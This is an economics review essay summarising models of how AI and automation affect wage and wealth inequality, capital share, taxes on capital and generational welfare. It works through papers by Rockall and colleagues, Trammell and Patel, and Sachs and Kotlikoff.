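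Rockall and colleagues use the Wealth and Assets Survey, which records jobs, pay and assets in Britain. Their sample covers 28,588 employees in 14,780 households between April 2016 and March 2020. They rank occupations by how far AI applications overlap with the abilities each job needs, and count the highest-ranked ones as exposed, up to 30 percent of all hours worked. For routine automation, they do the same but rank occupations by their share of routine tasks.

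About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile are in jobs exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. Routine automation has the opposite pattern, exposing nearly half of the lowest-paid workers and under a fifth of the highest-paid. High earners also own the most wealth and hold more of it in shares and in pensions whose value depends on the market, so they gain the most from higher returns on capital.

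In the simulation, each percentile of the income distribution is a separate group of workers who cannot change occupation. Nobody becomes unemployed, but demand for displaced workers falls and their wages fall with it. Rockall and colleagues assume that AI raises the capital share by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as routine automation did between 1980 and 2014.

The table gives the change in each outcome, with Gini coefficients in hundredths.

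| Outcome | Routine automation | AI | AI that also complements workers | AI, with firms choosing how much to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital share, percentage points | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

AI narrows wage inequality by lowering pay at the top, while higher productivity raises pay at the bottom. Wealth inequality still grows about as much as it did under routine automation. The best-paid workers as a group gain more from their investments than they lose in wages, although a well-paid worker with few savings would not.

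Wage inequality falls less if AI complements high earners' work. AI can affect a job without being able to take it over, and an index based on each job's working conditions suggests that AI is more likely to complement the work of high earners. When Rockall and colleagues raise the value of such work in production, the wage Gini falls by only 0.22 points. If AI also raises productivity in every occupation, the average wage rises by 1.6 percent, with no further change in inequality.

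The rise in wealth inequality is much steadier. In every column of the table, the wealth Gini rises by about 1.3 points for each extra point of capital share, and it makes little difference which workers AI displaces. The forecast for wealth inequality therefore depends on how far AI raises the capital share, which most of these simulations assume.

### When firms choose how much AI to adopt

In the last column of the table, the capital share is a result of the model. Tasks differ in complexity, q. A person needs the same amount of time for any task, but a machine needs an amount of capital proportional to q^λ, with λ = 3. A firm automates a task if capital is cheaper than labour, so the most complex task it automates is

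q* = (effective wage / cost of capital)^(1/λ)

If the wage is twice as high, the firm automates tasks up to 26 percent more complex. Firms can also pay for a technology that reduces the capital a complex task requires. The exponent then becomes (1 + β)/λ, where β measures how useful the technology is in that occupation. With β = 0.2, the same doubling raises the complexity limit by 32 percent.

Firms thus adopt AI most where it replaces expensive workers. Rockall and colleagues assume that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 percent by 2048, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots in Britain did between 1980 and 2014. The capital share then rises by 10.2 percentage points, nearly twice as much as under routine automation with the same fall in cost. Output rises by a fifth, the average wage hardly changes, and the wealth Gini rises by 13.67 points.

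### A 15 percent tax on capital

Rockall and colleagues also use this version of the model to study how a tax would discourage firms from adopting AI. Their tax adds 15 percent to firms' cost of capital, and they divide the revenue equally among all households.

| Change caused by the tax | After routine automation | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −2.12 | −3.74 |
| Wage Gini, before the payment | −0.34 | +0.70 |
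| Wage Gini, including the payment | −3.83 | −3.44 |
| Capital share, percentage points | −0.80 | −1.60 |
| Output | −15.5% | −26.9% |
| Average wage | −8.7% | −11.8% |

After AI, the tax raises revenue equal to 5.6 percent of the economy's total output before the tax, but it lowers output by 26.9 percent, to about 12 percent below its level before AI arrived. The lowest-paid workers gain once the payment is included, but the average worker is worse off.

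Lost adoption cannot explain most of such a large fall. The tax reverses only 1.6 of the 10.2 percentage points that AI added to the capital share, and a proportional fall in output would be about 3 percent.

The smaller capital stock matters more. With this production function, long-run output is proportional to the cost of capital raised to the power −α/(1 − α), where α is the capital share. The paper's calibration implies a capital share of about 52 percent after AI. If savers still required the same return after tax, a 15 percent increase in the cost of capital would reduce output by about 14 percent. After routine automation, the capital share is 42 percent and the same calculation gives a loss of under 10 percent, so the higher capital share largely explains why the tax does more damage after AI.

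The tax is also larger relative to savers' return than its rate suggests, because it applies to the full cost of capital, including depreciation. If capital costs 11.5 percent a year and 6.5 percent of that is the return to savers, the tax adds 1.7 percentage points, more than a quarter of the return.

Lost adoption and the smaller capital stock together account for a loss of about 17 percent. Some of the remainder may arise because the paper's appendix applies the tax twice, first to firms' costs and then to households' returns. Taking 15 percent from savers as well would raise firms' cost of capital by about another 10 percent and bring the total loss to around 25 percent. The appendix also includes a separate productivity loss that grows with the tax. The household equation in the main text omits the second deduction, and Rockall and colleagues do not break down the loss by cause. The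 26.9 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of what a 15 percent tax on capital income would cost.

### Newer models of unequal exposure

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) reach a different conclusion about wages. They treat AI hardware as a separate kind of capital from buildings and other equipment. Their economy has three groups: workers without a college degree, workers with one, and entrepreneurs, who make up 7.5 percent of the population and own all the capital. Workers spend everything they receive, which for graduates includes a fixed share of the entrepreneurs' after-tax income.

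Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and the combination of graduate labour and equipment. Because this is below 1, the two are complements, so more AI raises the value of graduates' work. Halving the price of AI raises output by 1 percent and lifts graduates' wages from 1.82 to 1.85 times those of other workers. In the IMF simulation without complementarity, AI instead lowers high earners' wages.

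The estimate relies on past investment in computers and related equipment, because data on AI hardware cover only a few years. The effects of computers, which helped graduates do their jobs, may differ from those of AI that can do the jobs itself. Luduvice and Pinheiro have more direct data on prices, and find that the quality-adjusted price of AI chips fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. That is already more than the 80 percent fall in adoption costs that Rockall and colleagues assume by 2048. Hardware is only part of the cost of adopting AI, but the comparison suggests that adoption could be faster than in the IMF simulation.

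In a second experiment, Luduvice and Pinheiro double the weight of AI in production without making it cheaper. Output falls by 1.9 percent because production relies more on AI, which is scarce, and less on abundant inputs. Graduates' wages fall to 1.73 times those of other workers. The experiment might describe managers who order their staff to use AI before it is useful. It fits voluntary adoption less well, since a firm has no reason to switch to a method that produces less. When AI also becomes cheaper, output stays almost the same.

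Neither change can set off the growth of fortunes that *Uneven Growth* describes, because the entrepreneurs in this model never lose their wealth and their patience fixes the long-run after-tax return. More demand for AI therefore leads to more AI capital and no lasting return gap. The model can show which of the three groups gains, but it cannot show wealth becoming more concentrated within a group.

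Its results for taxes also differ sharply from the IMF's, because AI capital earns only 1.3 percent of income in the model. The tax rate that raises the most revenue is about 92 percent of AI income after depreciation. It lowers output by only 1.8 percent but raises little money, increasing government payments from 2.9 to 3.4 percent of the average worker's income. If the price of AI halved, paying everyone $12,000 a year would require an 84 percent tax on AI income and raising the consumption tax from 6.4 to 28 percent. Workers without a degree would gain the equivalent of 3.7 percent more consumption for life, while graduates would lose 4.6 percent and entrepreneurs 8.2 percent.

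In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) let workers change occupation and learn on the job, which the IMF model rules out. They find that AI narrows wage inequality and raises average wages whether it progresses slowly or rapidly. The main reason is that AI makes tasks simpler, so less skilled workers can compete for jobs previously closed to them. The cost of adopting AI is highest for these workers, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

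All these models compare broad groups of workers, while experiments with AI usually compare people in the same job. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten experiments that measured who gained most. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven, including those on coding, legal work and customer support, and widened it in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

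Benzell and Myers use a model of a job with two tasks to explain how both results can occur. In the simplest case, a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks, and workers hand a task to AI once AI is better at it than they are. Suppose one worker has skills of 4 and 9, and another has skills of 1 and 2.25. They produce 6 and 1.5, a gap of 4.5. If AI can do the first task at level 4, only the weaker worker uses it, and the gap shrinks to 3. If AI reaches level 16, both workers use it and produce 12 and 6, and the gap grows to 6 because the stronger worker is still better at the second task.

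A different pattern of skills can reverse the order. A worker with skills of 9 and 1 produces 3, and a worker with skills of 1 and 4 produces 2. AI that does the second task at level 4 helps only the first worker, who was already ahead, and widens the gap from 1 to 4. In their 2026 revision, Benzell and Myers report that inequality falls and then rises in many of the cases they study, so the effect on inequality measured in an experiment with today's AI may be the opposite of a better version's effect.

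This result depends on the measure of inequality. In the first example, the stronger worker's output falls from four times the weaker worker's to twice as much and stays there however good the AI becomes, so the Gini coefficient would not rise again. If the tasks are stronger complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9 and then climbs back towards 4, because the task that people still do limits output more and more.

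If AI becomes better than both workers at both tasks, the workers produce the same amount and the gap between them disappears. Benzell and Myers find that the shortest path to equality is for AI to improve at all tasks together. But their model covers only what workers produce, and nobody in it owns the AI.

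## Does inequality settle or keep growing once machines can do every task?

Once AI does every task better than people, income depends mainly on what people own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that ownership would then become ever more concentrated unless governments redistributed capital. Critics question almost every step of this argument, including the claim that workers' share of income would vanish and the assumption that people would still own the machines.

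### Trammell and Patel's argument

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour were gross complements. When the rich accumulated capital, they raised wages and lowered the capital share, so the concentration of wealth corrected itself.

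Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. As further evidence, they note that the richest economies have grown at a fairly constant pace for centuries. If capital could already expand production without more workers, each improvement in technology could permanently raise the growth rate.

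Their case for the future rests on four premises:

1. Machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Trammell and Patel call this full automation. People may still work, even for high wages, but production does not depend on them.
2. Extra capital then hardly lowers its own return, so the capital share approaches 100 percent.
3. Some people persistently save more of their income than others, or earn higher returns.
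4. No war, spendthrift heir or steeply progressive tax cuts the largest fortunes down.

If all four conditions hold, income inequality keeps growing. Almost everything eventually belongs to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. Within that group, those who save the most and invest for long-run growth end up with almost all of it.

Without the third premise, inequality would rise once and then settle. If people all had the same saving rate, return and tax rate, and faced no shocks, everyone's wealth would grow at the same pace. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might then stay at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

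The starting Gini coefficients for the United States are 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is somewhat below Krusell and Ríos-Rull's 0.83. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to match the wealth coefficient.

But people hold different assets. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Company shares should rise much more in value, but 42 percent of Americans own none. The wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Even if holdings were equal within each of these groups, the Gini coefficient for shares would be 0.9, so Trammell and Patel put the true figure well above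 that.

### How small differences compound

When all income comes from capital, a household that saves a fraction s of its income and earns a return r increases its wealth at the rate s × r. If two fortunes grow continuously at rates g₁ and g₂, the ratio between them changes over t years by a factor of

e^((g₁ − g₂) × t)

If two equal fortunes grow at 5 and 4 percent a year, compounded continuously, the larger is 2.7 times the smaller after a century. At 20 and 18 percent, it is 7.4 times the smaller, even though the slower growth rate is now only a tenth below the faster one instead of a fifth.

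Higher returns therefore widen the wealth gap between families even if their saving habits don't change. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one saves all its income while the other saves 90 percent. After a century, the first family is 1.6 times as rich as the second if the return is 5 percent, and 7.4 times as rich if the return is 20 percent.

Wealth diverges much more slowly if families' saving habits do not last. Suppose each family's wealth grows at 20 or 18 percent a year, with equal odds, and the rate is redrawn every 25 years. After a century, the typical gap between two families is about twofold and still widening. Trammell and Patel expect saving habits to become more durable, because trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants who cannot spend it quickly, and AI may make such restrictions easier to enforce.

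Returns differ between large and small investors partly because some investments have fixed costs. Spending $10,000 to check a company's technology uses up 10 percent of a $100,000 investment but 0.01 percent of a $100 million one. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to most people. AI might narrow these gaps by making companies easier to value or by pooling small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that it would eliminate them.

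Differences in attitudes to risk can also concentrate wealth. Suppose an investment gains 60 percent or loses 40 percent each year with equal odds, for an average gain of 10 percent. Someone who puts everything into it has 96 percent of their starting wealth after one good year and one bad year, since 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. Someone who keeps half their wealth in cash, and restores that split every year, has 104 percent. The Kelly rule gives the split that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which here puts about 42 percent in the risky investment. According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

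Inequality can stop growing if families occasionally lose their whole fortunes, but it may settle at an extreme level. In *Uneven Growth*, such losses produce a Pareto tail, and the model's equations imply a Gini coefficient of α/(2 − α), where α is the net capital share. The coefficient is 0.18 when α is 30 percent, 0.82 when it is 90 percent and 0.98 when it is 99 percent. A family that loses everything normally rebuilds its savings from wages, but this is almost impossible when wages are a tiny part of income.

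Trammell and Patel expect the same logic to apply to gaps between countries and between generations. Poor countries have caught up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. Once machines no longer need workers, a country's relative income would depend mainly on how much capital it already has. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income. Young people could no longer build wealth from their pay, so they would depend on what their parents gave them.

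### Can the capital share stop short of 100 percent?

A rising capital share need not approach 100 percent. Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly that it will. If capital and labour are gross substitutes, the return on capital falls towards a floor above zero as machines accumulate. Capital keeps growing forever only if that floor is above the return owners need to compensate for their impatience and the machines' loss of value.

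For example, suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2. In the standard growth model, if the floor on the return to capital is below the required return, the capital share settles at the floor divided by the required return. With a floor of 25 percent a year and a required return of 33 percent, it settles at 76 percent. If the required return is instead 13 percent, which is below the floor, capital grows without limit and its share approaches 100 percent.

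Albrecht thinks the required return on AI equipment could well be as high as 33 percent, with 3 percent for impatience and 30 percent for depreciation. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also makes older machines obsolete, so their owners need a higher return to recover the loss.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because machines become obsolete when better or cheaper ones arrive. Suppose a machine costs $100, interest is 3 percent, wear is 10 percent and the price of equivalent machines falls by 20 percent a year. The owner must earn $33 in the first year to cover interest, wear and the fall in price. Ten years later, an equivalent new machine costs about $11, so its owner needs to earn only about $3.50 in the first year. Obsolescence raises the required return as a percentage of the price, but the falling price makes capital easier to accumulate. A lasting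 shortage of land or energy would be a more serious obstacle.

### When automation outruns capital

Whether inequality settles can also depend on how quickly automation proceeds, which Bond and Kremens study in a March 2026 draft. In their model, tasks are complements, people choose how many hours to work, and households differ only in how much it costs them to hold capital. A lower cost works like a permanently higher return, and in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's economy a permanently higher return is enough to give one family all the capital.

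The model has three regimes. With slow automation, the labour share is stable in the long run. With fast automation, the economy reaches capital dominance, in which the capital share approaches 100 percent. At intermediate speeds, two steady states are possible, so the pace of automation alone does not determine where the economy ends up.

A simpler case than theirs, with fixed working hours and a single threshold, shows why speed matters. It combines the production function from Aghion, Jones and Jones with the saving condition, r = ρ + σg. If β is the share of tasks that machines do, the labour share is proportional to

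(1 − β)^(1/λ) × (Y/L)^((1 − λ)/λ)

Automation lowers the first term. Growth in output per worker raises the second, because tasks are complements (λ is below 1) and labour becomes scarcer relative to output. If the share of tasks left to people falls at rate a, the two effects cancel when output grows at rate a/(1 − λ).

But output cannot grow that fast unless households save enough. Let r* be the net return on capital when machines do everything. In the long run the return cannot exceed r*, so growth cannot exceed (r* − ρ)/σ. The labour share is therefore stable only if

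a < (1 − λ) × (r* − ρ)/σ

In the table, λ = 0.5, ρ = 2 percent, σ = 2, r* = 22 percent and depreciation is 5 percent. Growth cannot exceed 10 percent, and the threshold for a is 5 percent a year. At that rate, the share of tasks left to people halves every 14 years.

| Yearly fall in people's share of tasks | Long-run growth of output | Long-run path of wages | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
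| 1% | 2% | Grow 2% a year | 36% |
| 4% | 8% | Grow 8% a year | 8% |
| 6% | 10% | Grow 8% a year | Approaches zero |
| 12% | 10% | Fall to the rent on an equivalent machine | Approaches zero |

Wages can therefore rise rapidly even when capital dominates. In the third row, wages double about every nine years, but owners' incomes grow faster. As in Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall only if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

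If households in this simple case differ in their holding costs, those with the lowest cost end up owning nearly all the capital. Below the threshold, the gap between owners and workers stops widening in proportional terms, because everyone else's wages keep pace with output. Above it, that gap grows forever, and owners also diverge from one another. With σ = 2, a holding cost 2 percentage points higher slows a household's consumption growth by 1 point a year, which produces a 2.7-fold difference in consumption after a century.

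Bond and Kremens calibrate their model and find that automation in the United States is currently below the speed needed for capital dominance. That result depends on estimates of AI's pace that may already be dated, and automation could speed up. In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, people's share of tasks reaches zero within 5 or 20 years, which is faster than any such threshold.

Bond and Kremens also compare redistribution with slowing automation. In the simple case, suppose people's share of tasks is falling by 6 percent a year. Slowing this to 4 percent would reduce long-run growth from 10 to 8 percent and preserve a labour share of 8 percent. A 20 percent tax on the net return to capital would reduce growth to 7.8 percent and raise 16 percent of output, which the government could divide among everyone. The tax would therefore provide about twice as much income while reducing growth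 by nearly the same amount.

It would also lower the threshold from 5 to 3.9 percent, because people would accumulate capital more slowly. An economy automating just slowly enough to keep its labour share stable could therefore shift to capital dominance. The two policies might compare differently in Bond and Kremens's model, where people can respond to either one by changing how many hours they work.

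### Will people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects people to keep finding paid work. In *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), he argued that people want performances, art and company from other people because those people are human. Earlier automation also created jobs that nobody had foreseen. Agriculture employed 81 percent of American workers in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later, and workers moved into other jobs.

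Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild taste for human work could be enough. He gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work consumed. Human work can never add more than a tenth of what machine-made goods can. But its quantity is limited, while machines keep multiplying, so each extra machine-made good eventually becomes almost worthless.

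Each good's price is proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit of it. If L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. This reverses the usual prediction that the labour share falls to zero. Trammell says standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they treat everything people buy as a single kind of output, which machines can make more of without limit.

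He still thinks the labour share will probably approach zero, for several reasons:

- Natural beaches, historical artefacts and newly invented products may stay scarce too, and compete with human work for people's money.
- Some goods are valuable mainly when a buyer has more of them than a rival does. If victory goes to whichever army spends most, military spending can keep rising however much equipment already exists.
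- Some people may never have enough of certain things, such as extra years of life or the means to help others.
- Consuming human work takes time. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, a person might decline a free ticket to a human performance.

In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell added that a Mongolian of the distant past might have expected people to soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and to spend all their additional income on singers. Instead, people invented more things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

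In the same interview, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, suggested that performers are the wrong model for future human work. A doctor's job might survive because patients will pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person, even if machines do everything else. Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. They bid much more for a unique print made by a person than for a unique print made by AI. They bid much less for the human-made print when it was one of 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect their bids for the AI print.

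The experiment supports Thompson's view that people value human origin, but it gives little evidence of whether they would spend half their income on it. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say in which jobs customers value a human worker, or how much they would pay to keep one. Current spending shows no sign of a large human sector either. According to Trammell, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

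Who owns the capital also affects workers' share of income. Suppose everyone spends half of their consumption on human services, and machines provide everything else, including new machines. If owners and workers both spend all their income, workers receive 50 percent of total income. If owners instead save 80 percent of theirs while workers still spend everything, workers receive only 17 percent. The high savers who come to dominate in Trammell and Patel's argument would therefore weaken the demand for human work, unless they spent much more of their income on it.

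Even a high labour share would not guarantee that income is spread widely. Trammell notes that a few star entertainers might earn most of the labour income.

### Would equal investment advice freeze the distribution?

The blogger Scott Alexander made a different forecast before Trammell and Patel published theirs. His early 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, responds to an essay predicting that everyone would have almost equally good AI investment advisers. Everyone would then earn the same return, and the proportional wealth gaps between rich and poor would stay the same. Alexander likewise writes that wealth inequality would stop growing after AI takes over all work.

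Trammell and Patel agree that AI will largely eliminate differences in investment skill. They expect people who spend the same amount on advice to get equally good advice, but the rich can spend more in total and have access to more investments. More importantly, wealth can grow at different rates even when returns are equal, because people with the same adviser can still save different amounts or take different risks.

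Equal returns would keep the distribution of wealth fixed only if people also saved at the same rate. In one of Alexander's own examples, returns are about 1,000-fold a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while someone who spends it all has only the next $50,000 payment.

Alexander also considers large families, which have historically broken up many fortunes. If every heir has four children, each great-grandchild inherits one sixty-fourth of the original fortune. But he doubts this would matter much, because other rich people would have fewer children and keep their fortunes intact.

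### Who would own the machines?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the logic but rejects the premises in *Dos Capital* (2026). He writes that the conclusion is "basic math" if one grants several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave implicit: that people survive, own most of the capital and make sensible decisions in a world of minds far more capable than theirs, and that every government respects private property forever, on any scale.

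He thinks AIs that could own property would earn the best returns and end up with all the capital. If they could not, he doubts that a system of property could work when AIs did most of the economy's business. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such extraordinarily capable AI operating under the property laws of 2025. The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* similarly criticizes the belief that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies.

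Alexander considers a kinder scenario, in which well-aligned AIs gradually remove inequality themselves. He is not optimistic, because AI companies and governments each have an interest in AI systems that obey them.

Trammell and Patel ask what follows if growth comes from capital and Piketty's account of saving and returns applies. Doubts about property do not refute this conditional argument, but they make it much less useful as a forecast. The doubts also do not imply equality. If AIs can own capital and save almost everything they earn, the same compounding favours them over people. If property law breaks down, the distribution of wealth depends on who has the power to take it.

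Property rules could also change in less drastic ways. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 forum post, disputes a scenario in which people receive claims to galaxies and the wealthy then buy up other people's. It argues that the people who design the system can choose whether owners may sell their claims. A ban on sales would prevent the wealthy from buying up claims, but owners' wealth could still diverge if they put their resources to work at different rates.

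### Taxes, giving and the remaining gap

Several critics doubt that inequality would matter much amid such abundance. Thompson asks why people would need to own robots if robots already met all their material needs. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks people without capital would need redistribution or charity, since they could otherwise starve, but he expects a very small tax to be enough.

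The arithmetic supports him on poverty. If output per person were a hundred times today's, 1 percent of it, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income. A flat 1 percent income tax would pay for this, but it would lower a Gini coefficient of 0.95 only to about 0.94. Such a tax could satisfy anyone who mainly wants to prevent poverty. Trammell and Patel also want to keep power widely distributed, so they recommend a global, steeply progressive tax on capital. Mowshowitz agrees that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth brings power.

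Alexander considers it fairly likely that governments would step in. Voters who reject wealth taxes while the economy needs entrepreneurs might support them if the alternative is rule by plutocrats who never die and do no work. Trammell and Patel also think redistribution could become easier within a democracy, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work. But they expect capital to move between countries more easily, so a tax in one country would drive investment to another.

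Private giving could feed everyone, but it would not by itself stop wealth from concentrating. Suppose two equal fortunes each earn 20 percent a year. One owner gives away 5 percent of the fortune every year, while the other reinvests everything. After a century, the second fortune is about 150 times as large as the first. Unless nearly all the largest owners give, those who do not will hold a growing share of the wealth.

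## Can automation leave households with less capital and lower consumption?

In most of the models described so far, automation raises the return on capital, and owners respond by accumulating more. But the capital stock can shrink if automation lowers the wages that savers live on or makes existing machines and skills obsolete. In the models below, firms sell everything they produce, so the losses do not come from weak spending.

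### When saving comes out of wages

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, study an economy of overlapping generations. Everyone does unskilled work when young, consumes half of their wage and invests the other half in machines or in their own skills. When old, people spend all the income from their machines and skills and leave nothing to their children. Machines and skills last one period, roughly a generation.

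Output in their example is

10 × N^0.6 × H^0.4, where N = L + uM

Here H is the stock of skills, L is unskilled labour, M is the number of machines and u is each machine's efficiency. Machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers and complements to skilled ones. The paper's text gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results follow from 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows what happens when u unexpectedly rises from 1 to 10.

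| | Before | When machines improve | One generation later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Income of the old | 13.0 | 49.4 | 25.7 | 20.6 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of people then young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Before machines improve, a young worker earns 5.10 and invests 2.55. After they improve, each machine does the work of ten unskilled people. Output almost triples, but the wage halves. The old own all the machines and skills, so their income nearly quadruples, and they spend it. The young can invest only 1.27, which leaves the next generation with half as much capital.

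The wage then falls again, to 2.03, because savers put a smaller share of their money into skills, which make unskilled workers more productive. After that it stops falling. Shrinking total savings reduce output but not the wage, which in this example depends only on the balance between skills and everything else.

In the long run, machines and skills together are 60 percent below their original level, but output is 25 percent higher and total consumption is about 39 percent higher. The "misery" in the paper's title refers to lifetime wellbeing. People consume 60 percent less when young and 59 percent more when old, which leaves them as badly off as if they had lost 20 percent of their original consumption at both ages.

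### When later generations lose

In *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018), firms can produce goods with workers and ordinary machines, or with robots alone. When robots improve, savers move money out of ordinary machines until both investments earn the same return. This leaves workers with less equipment, so their wages fall. Later generations also earn more on their savings, so lower wages alone are not enough to make them worse off. The paper derives a simple condition under which they are worse off overall.

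Let η be the weight in production of the investment that helps young workers, which means ordinary machines here and skills in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example. For each 1 percent rise in the return on savings, the wage falls by about η/(1 − η) percent. Someone who saves a fraction s of their wage values a 1 percent higher return as much as an s percent higher wage. Later generations therefore lose if

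η/(1 − η) > s

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, η is 0.4 and s is 0.5. The left side is 0.67, so later generations lose.

Total output and consumption can fall too. Suppose η is 0.4, young people save 35 percent of their wage, and robots improve so that each unit invested returns 3 units a generation later instead of 2. In the long run, wages and the capital stock fall by 24 percent, output by 8 percent and total consumption by 4 percent. Lifetime wellbeing falls by the equivalent of a 12 percent cut in consumption.

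The result is sensitive to these numbers. In *Automation and Welfare*, an IMF working paper, Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras (2024) rebuild Sachs and Kotlikoff's model with η at 0.26 and machines that become 35 percent more efficient. The wage falls from 2.82 to 2.61, but the left side of the condition is only 0.35. Later generations are about 3 percent better off because the higher return outweighs the lower wage.

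The effect of automation can also depend on how far technology advances. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that in some versions of their model, small improvements in robots harm later generations while large ones help them. In the richest version, the economy may grow indefinitely once robots are productive enough.

All these results require machines to be very good substitutes for some workers. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's general model, better machines lower the unskilled wage only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled labour exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the elasticity between skills and the combined input N, divided by the share of income that goes to skills. If the elasticity between skills and N is 1 and the share is 0.4, the threshold is 2.5. If the two elasticities are equal, better machines always raise the unskilled wage.

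### A boom before the decline

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff, Lagarda and Sachs, applies the same logic to software. As Kotlikoff describes it in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, firms produce output with capital and computer code. Young people choose between writing code and a job that machines cannot do, represented in the paper by working as a priest. As in the earlier model, people save when young and spend everything before they die.

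Suppose code starts to last longer. Each line a programmer writes is now worth more, so programmers' pay rises and some priests retrain as programmers. Since fewer priests remain, their pay rises too. The young save more, the capital stock grows and output rises sharply. But as old code accumulates, programmers compete with the work of people who have retired or died. Demand for new code drops, wages fall, and the young save less. If the capital stock shrinks enough, output ends up below its original level even though the economy has more and better code.

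A period of rising wages and investment therefore does not prove that later generations will gain. But the model's assumptions are extreme, and Kotlikoff reports that journals repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural.

### Would parents share the gains?

The harm to later generations also depends on the old spending their whole windfall on themselves. As automation widens the gap in consumption between old and young, parents need less altruism to start giving money to their children. In the long run of Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, old people consume about 20 times as much as young people, so under the model's preferences an extra unit of consumption is worth about 20 times as much to the young. A parent who cared even a twentieth as much about a child's wellbeing as about their own would then start to give. Before the machines improved, the ratio was about 5, so only parents who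 cared at least a fifth as much would have given.

Ghazanchyan and colleagues extend the model to include parents who care about their children's wellbeing. If parents care enough, they leave bequests, their children invest part of the money, and consumption keeps growing from one generation to the next. In one simulation, parents leave bequests only if they give a child's wellbeing at least 28 percent of the weight they give their own. Below that threshold, the economy settles at a lower level, as in the original model.

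Kotlikoff argues that there is hardly any evidence of widespread altruism between generations in rich countries, and that older people are instead leaving their heirs large public debts and environmental damage. In contrast, Ghazanchyan and colleagues cite research in which about half of households plan to leave an estate, though they accept that many families cannot make such transfers. If only half of families leave bequests, automation can enrich their children and impoverish the children of the rest. Neither a model of purely selfish generations nor one with a single lasting household describes that outcome.

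Government transfers can replace bequests. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the state takes 0.25 of the 1.13 machines from the old when the technology improves. It keeps that amount invested and pays the income above replacement cost to each generation of young people. The old are still nearly twice as well off as they would have been without the new technology, and later generations are more than two and a half times as well off as before.

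### Saving against the risk of losing a skill

Generations in these models face no personal risk. People who cannot insure against a fall in pay hold extra wealth, which is called precautionary saving. Suppose a household will consume either 50 or 150 next year, with equal odds. With σ = 2, an extra unit is worth 1/50² in the bad case and 1/150² in the good one, or 0.00022 on average. If the household were certain to consume 100, the extra unit would be worth 0.0001. The risk more than doubles the value of an extra unit of savings, although expected consumption is the same.

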